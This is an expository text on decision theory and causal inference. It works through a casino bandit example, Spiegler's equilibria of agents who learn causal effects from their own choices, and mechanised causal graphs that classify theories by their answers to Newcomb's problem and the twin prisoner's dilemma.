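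The casino has learned which machine people naturally choose in each situation and sets the chances of winning accordingly. An asterisk marks the natural choice.

| | Sober, no lights | Sober, lights | Drunk, no lights | Drunk, lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 0.10* | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20* |
| Machine 2 | 0.50 | 0.10* | 0.20* | 0.40 |

The law requires gambling machines to pay out at least 30% of the time. State inspectors pay randomly chosen gamblers to play one of two machines at random, and find that both machines pay out exactly 30% of the time. But gamblers who choose for themselves win only 15% of the time on either machine.

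Both machines have an evidential value of 0.15 and a causal value of 0.30, so the gambler is indifferent under either formula. The total variation and the total effect are both zero. Each machine has an experimental spurious effect of −0.15, but these effects cancel because total variation depends on the difference between them. An analyst who looked only at the difference between the machines would find no sign of confounding.

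The gambler can do better by noticing which machine they are about to play. Bareinboim and colleagues call their rule the regret decision criterion. For a gambler inclined towards machine x, it selects the machine a that maximises

E[Y_a | inclination = x]

where Y_a is 1 if the gambler would win on machine a and 0 otherwise. Someone inclined towards machine 1 is either sober with no lights or drunk with lights. They would win 15% of the time on machine 1 and (0.50 + 0.40)/2 = 45% of the time on machine 2. The numbers are the same for someone inclined towards machine 2, so everyone should go against their inclination. In this example that is as good as knowing about the drink and the lights, because the natural choice is the worse machine in all four situations.

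With two machines, the gambler can work this out from the two sets of results. Machine 2 pays 0.30 on average when assigned at random, and 0.15 to the half of gamblers who are inclined towards it, so it must pay 0.45 to the other half. With more machines, the gambler needs either a causal graph or a different experiment that interrupts players just before they act, records which machine they were about to play, and then assigns them one at random.

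In a second set of payouts, the two formulas recommend different machines and neither is right for everybody.

| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed win rate | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Win rate under random assignment | 0.35 | 0.375 |
| Win rate for those inclined towards machine 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Win rate for those inclined towards machine 2 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

Machine 1 ranks higher under the evidential formula, and machine 2 ranks higher under the causal formula. Playing against one's inclination wins 45% of the time, compared with 37.5% for always playing machine 2.

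Bareinboim and colleagues simulated 1,000 plays, repeated each simulation 1,000 times, and measured regret, which here means the winnings lost compared with making the best choice on every play. They used Thompson sampling, a standard method that plays each machine about as often as it seems likely to be the best.

| Method | Regret, first casino | Regret, second casino |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Thompson sampling | 150.5 | 83.6 |
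| With inclination as an input | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| With inclination and past gamblers' results | 0.9 | 4.7 |

Most of the improvement comes from using the inclination. The rest comes from records of how earlier gamblers fared when they followed their inclinations, which supply half of the required estimates in advance.

The inclination plays the same role as the urge in the tickle defence. The hidden causes influence the final choice only through the inclination, so once the agent observes it, a standard influence diagram can again represent the problem. In the casino, the tickle defence's premises hold by design, because the simulation gives the agent its inclination as data. A real gambler would have to notice the inclination in time and be able to resist it. The method also assumes that the casino does not respond to changes in how gamblers play. If gamblers started to play against their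 inclinations, a casino that set its payouts by their actual play would swap the rates.

### Learning from data that one's own choices produce

The gambler and the smoker are assumed to know the relevant probabilities. Spiegler (2025) drops that assumption in *Behavioral Causal Inference*. His decision-makers estimate effects from correlations in past behaviour, as people do when they compare the health of coffee drinkers with everyone else's.

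An agent chooses an action a, which is 0 or 1, and has a favourite action t. Choosing the other one costs θ, which is between 0 and 1. An outcome y also matters to the agent, so its utility is

y − θ if a ≠ t, and y if a = t

The action has no effect on y, so the best policy is always to choose the favourite. But the agent doesn't know this. It looks at a long record of other people's actions and outcomes, controls for some set C of recorded background variables, and takes what remains of the association to be causal:

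Δ(x) = E[y | a = 1, x_C] − E[y | a = 0, x_C]

where x_C are the agent's own values of those variables. With no controls, Δ is simply the total variation. The agent gives up its favourite action only if the apparent benefit is at least θ.

The record consists of choices that people made by this same procedure. Spiegler therefore looks for an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which everyone's choice is best according to the effect they estimate from the data that this pattern produces. (He adds a vanishingly small rate of random choices, so that both actions always appear in the record.)

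His main example is parents who wonder whether chess would improve their children's maths. Children who like chess are good at maths and the others are not, but playing makes no difference to their maths. Suppose 20% of children like chess, being good at maths has a value of 1, and making a reluctant child play has a value of −0.5.

If only the children who like chess play, every player is good at maths and nobody else is. The apparent effect is 1, so parents make all their children play, at an average cost of 0.4 per child. As reluctant children join in, the players' average maths results fall. Once nearly everyone plays, only about 20% of players are good at maths, and the apparent effect is less than the cost of making a reluctant child play. In equilibrium, a quarter of the reluctant children play. Half of the players are then good at maths, compared with none of the non-players, so the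 apparent effect is 0.5, which equals the cost for each reluctant child. The average loss is 0.1 per child.

The mistake therefore reduces the association it is based on. Under the best policy, the total variation would be 1, a by-product like the association between umbrellas and rain. Parents who misread this association as causal reduce the total variation to 0.5. It cannot settle lower in this example, because parents would then stop making reluctant children play and the association would recover.

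If the share γ of children who like chess is below θ, the equilibrium loss is γ(1 − θ), compared with θ(1 − γ) if parents acted once on the original data. When few children like chess and playing against one's wishes is very unpleasant, the equilibrium loss is close to 0 and the loss from acting once is close to 1.

Parents in this model know whether their own child likes chess, so they already have the "tickle", but they cannot use it because the public record omits children's tastes. They would need to compare players with non-players among children who share their child's taste, and that comparison would show no effect. The tickle defence therefore requires both introspection and knowledge of how the outcome depends on whatever the agent has noticed about itself.

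### When different people control for different things

Equilibrium gives less protection against loss when people use different control variables. Spiegler's results depend on whether the sets of controls are *nested*, meaning that for any two people with different controls, one controls for everything the other does and more. The table gives upper limits on the average loss. Without the equilibrium condition, the limit is 1.

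| | Nested controls | Controls not nested |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the same favourite action | 0 | 1 |
| Favourites differ, and the outcome depends only on them | γ(1 − γ) | The larger of γ and 1 − γ |
| Favourites differ, with no restriction on the outcome | Not known | 1 |

To see where the zero comes from, suppose some people control for age when judging a useless health measure, others do not, and everyone would rather avoid the measure. Those who control for age see that the measure does nothing and never use it. The others don't consider age, so their choices don't vary with it either. Since nobody's behaviour depends on age, age cannot confound the data, and ignoring it is harmless.

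Now suppose firms decide whether to make a useless investment that costs 0.6. Being profitable is worth 1, and a firm is profitable only if its finances and technology are both good. Each is good half the time, independently of the other. Half the firms employ a financial analyst, who controls only for finances, and the other half a technical analyst, who controls only for technology. In one equilibrium, each firm invests when the factor its analyst controls for is good.

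For example, a financial analyst whose firm has good finances compares other firms with good finances. Those that did not invest all had technical analysts who saw bad technology, so none were profitable. Those that invested include every firm with good technology and half of those with bad technology, so two-thirds were profitable. The analyst estimates that investing raises the chance of profit from zero to two-thirds, a gain that exceeds the cost of investing. Technical analysts make the same kind of mistake by controlling for technology but not finances. Half of all firms invest, and the average loss is 0.3. If the technical analysts stopped controlling for technology, the two groups' controls would be nested and nobody would invest, so extra information for one group can harm both.

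People who control for confounders can also help those who don't. In Spiegler's extreme-sports example, avoiding dangerous sports does prevent injuries, but raw statistics understate the danger because young people both enjoy these sports more and have a lower risk of injury to begin with. People who control for age avoid the sports however much they enjoy them, which weakens the link between age and behaviour and makes the raw statistics less misleading for everyone else.

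The figures in the table are worst cases, and the loss in a typical problem may be much smaller. Spiegler also notes that he has no general proof that people who learn over time would reach one of these equilibria.

### When the association runs through the policy

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor responds to how the agent is disposed to choose. This violates the remaining assumption, that the behaviour of other variables does not depend on the agent's policy. The hospital's score for average survival also violated this assumption.

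MacDermott and colleagues represent this with a mechanised causal graph. Every ordinary variable has an additional parent, its mechanism, which determines how it depends on its other parents. The mechanism of the decision is the agent's decision rule. Newcomb's problem is then

decision rule → decision → money

decision rule → prediction method → prediction → money

The path between decision and prediction runs backwards through the decision rule, so the association between them is spurious. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box has an evidential value of $990,000 and taking both has an evidential value of $11,000. The difference from taking both boxes instead of one is −$979,000, which combines a total effect of $1,000 with a spurious part of −$980,000.

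In the smoking lesion, acting on the spurious part of the association gains nothing, but in Newcomb's problem, people who take one box usually leave as millionaires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal decision theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality. They can add that it is rational to cultivate beforehand a disposition to take one box, even though taking one box is irrational when the time comes.

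In the mechanised graph of Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the decision rule to the predictor, so intervening on the rule changes the prediction. In the smoking lesion, the arrow runs from the gene to the person's decision rule, so intervening on the rule does not change the gene. The association in Newcomb's problem is therefore spurious for the decision but causal for the policy, while in the smoking lesion it is spurious for both.

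MacDermott and colleagues use this distinction to classify decision theories. An *updateless* theory evaluates whole decision rules without first taking account of what the agent has observed. *Functional* decision theory is updateless and also treats the rule as a piece of logic, so changing it changes every copy of the agent.

| Theory | How it evaluates a choice | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
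|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Observe the decision | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Causal | Set the decision | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateless evidential | Observe the rule | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless causal | Set the rule | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional | Set the rule in every copy | One box | One box | Cooperate |

In the transparent version, the agent can see into both boxes, and the predictor fills the second box only if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind if it saw the million. An evidential agent who sees the million learns nothing more from its choice, just as with a tickle, so it takes both boxes. The predictor usually foresees this and leaves the second box empty. These agents average $11,000, whereas agents that would take only the full box average $990,010.

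In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two agents with identical source code each do better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Physically changing one agent's rule doesn't change the other agent, so an updateless causal agent defects. A functional agent cooperates because it treats the two rules as one.

These theories also require different kinds of evidence. Observing similar agents is enough for the evidential formula. The causal formula requires an experiment that assigns decisions at random, in a way the predictor cannot foresee, and its updateless version requires one that assigns decision rules. For functional decision theory, MacDermott and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to find out, even in principle, what a logical intervention would do.

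The third assumption also matters for the earlier results on incentives. In a standard diagram, only descendants of the decision can have an impact incentive. Suppose Newcomb's agent chooses between two policies, always taking one box and always taking both, and the baseline is to take both. The one-box policy has higher expected winnings and changes the prediction. By Carey's definition, there is therefore an impact incentive on the prediction, although no path leads from the decision to the prediction. There is still no instrumental control incentive, because changing only the decision would not change the prediction.
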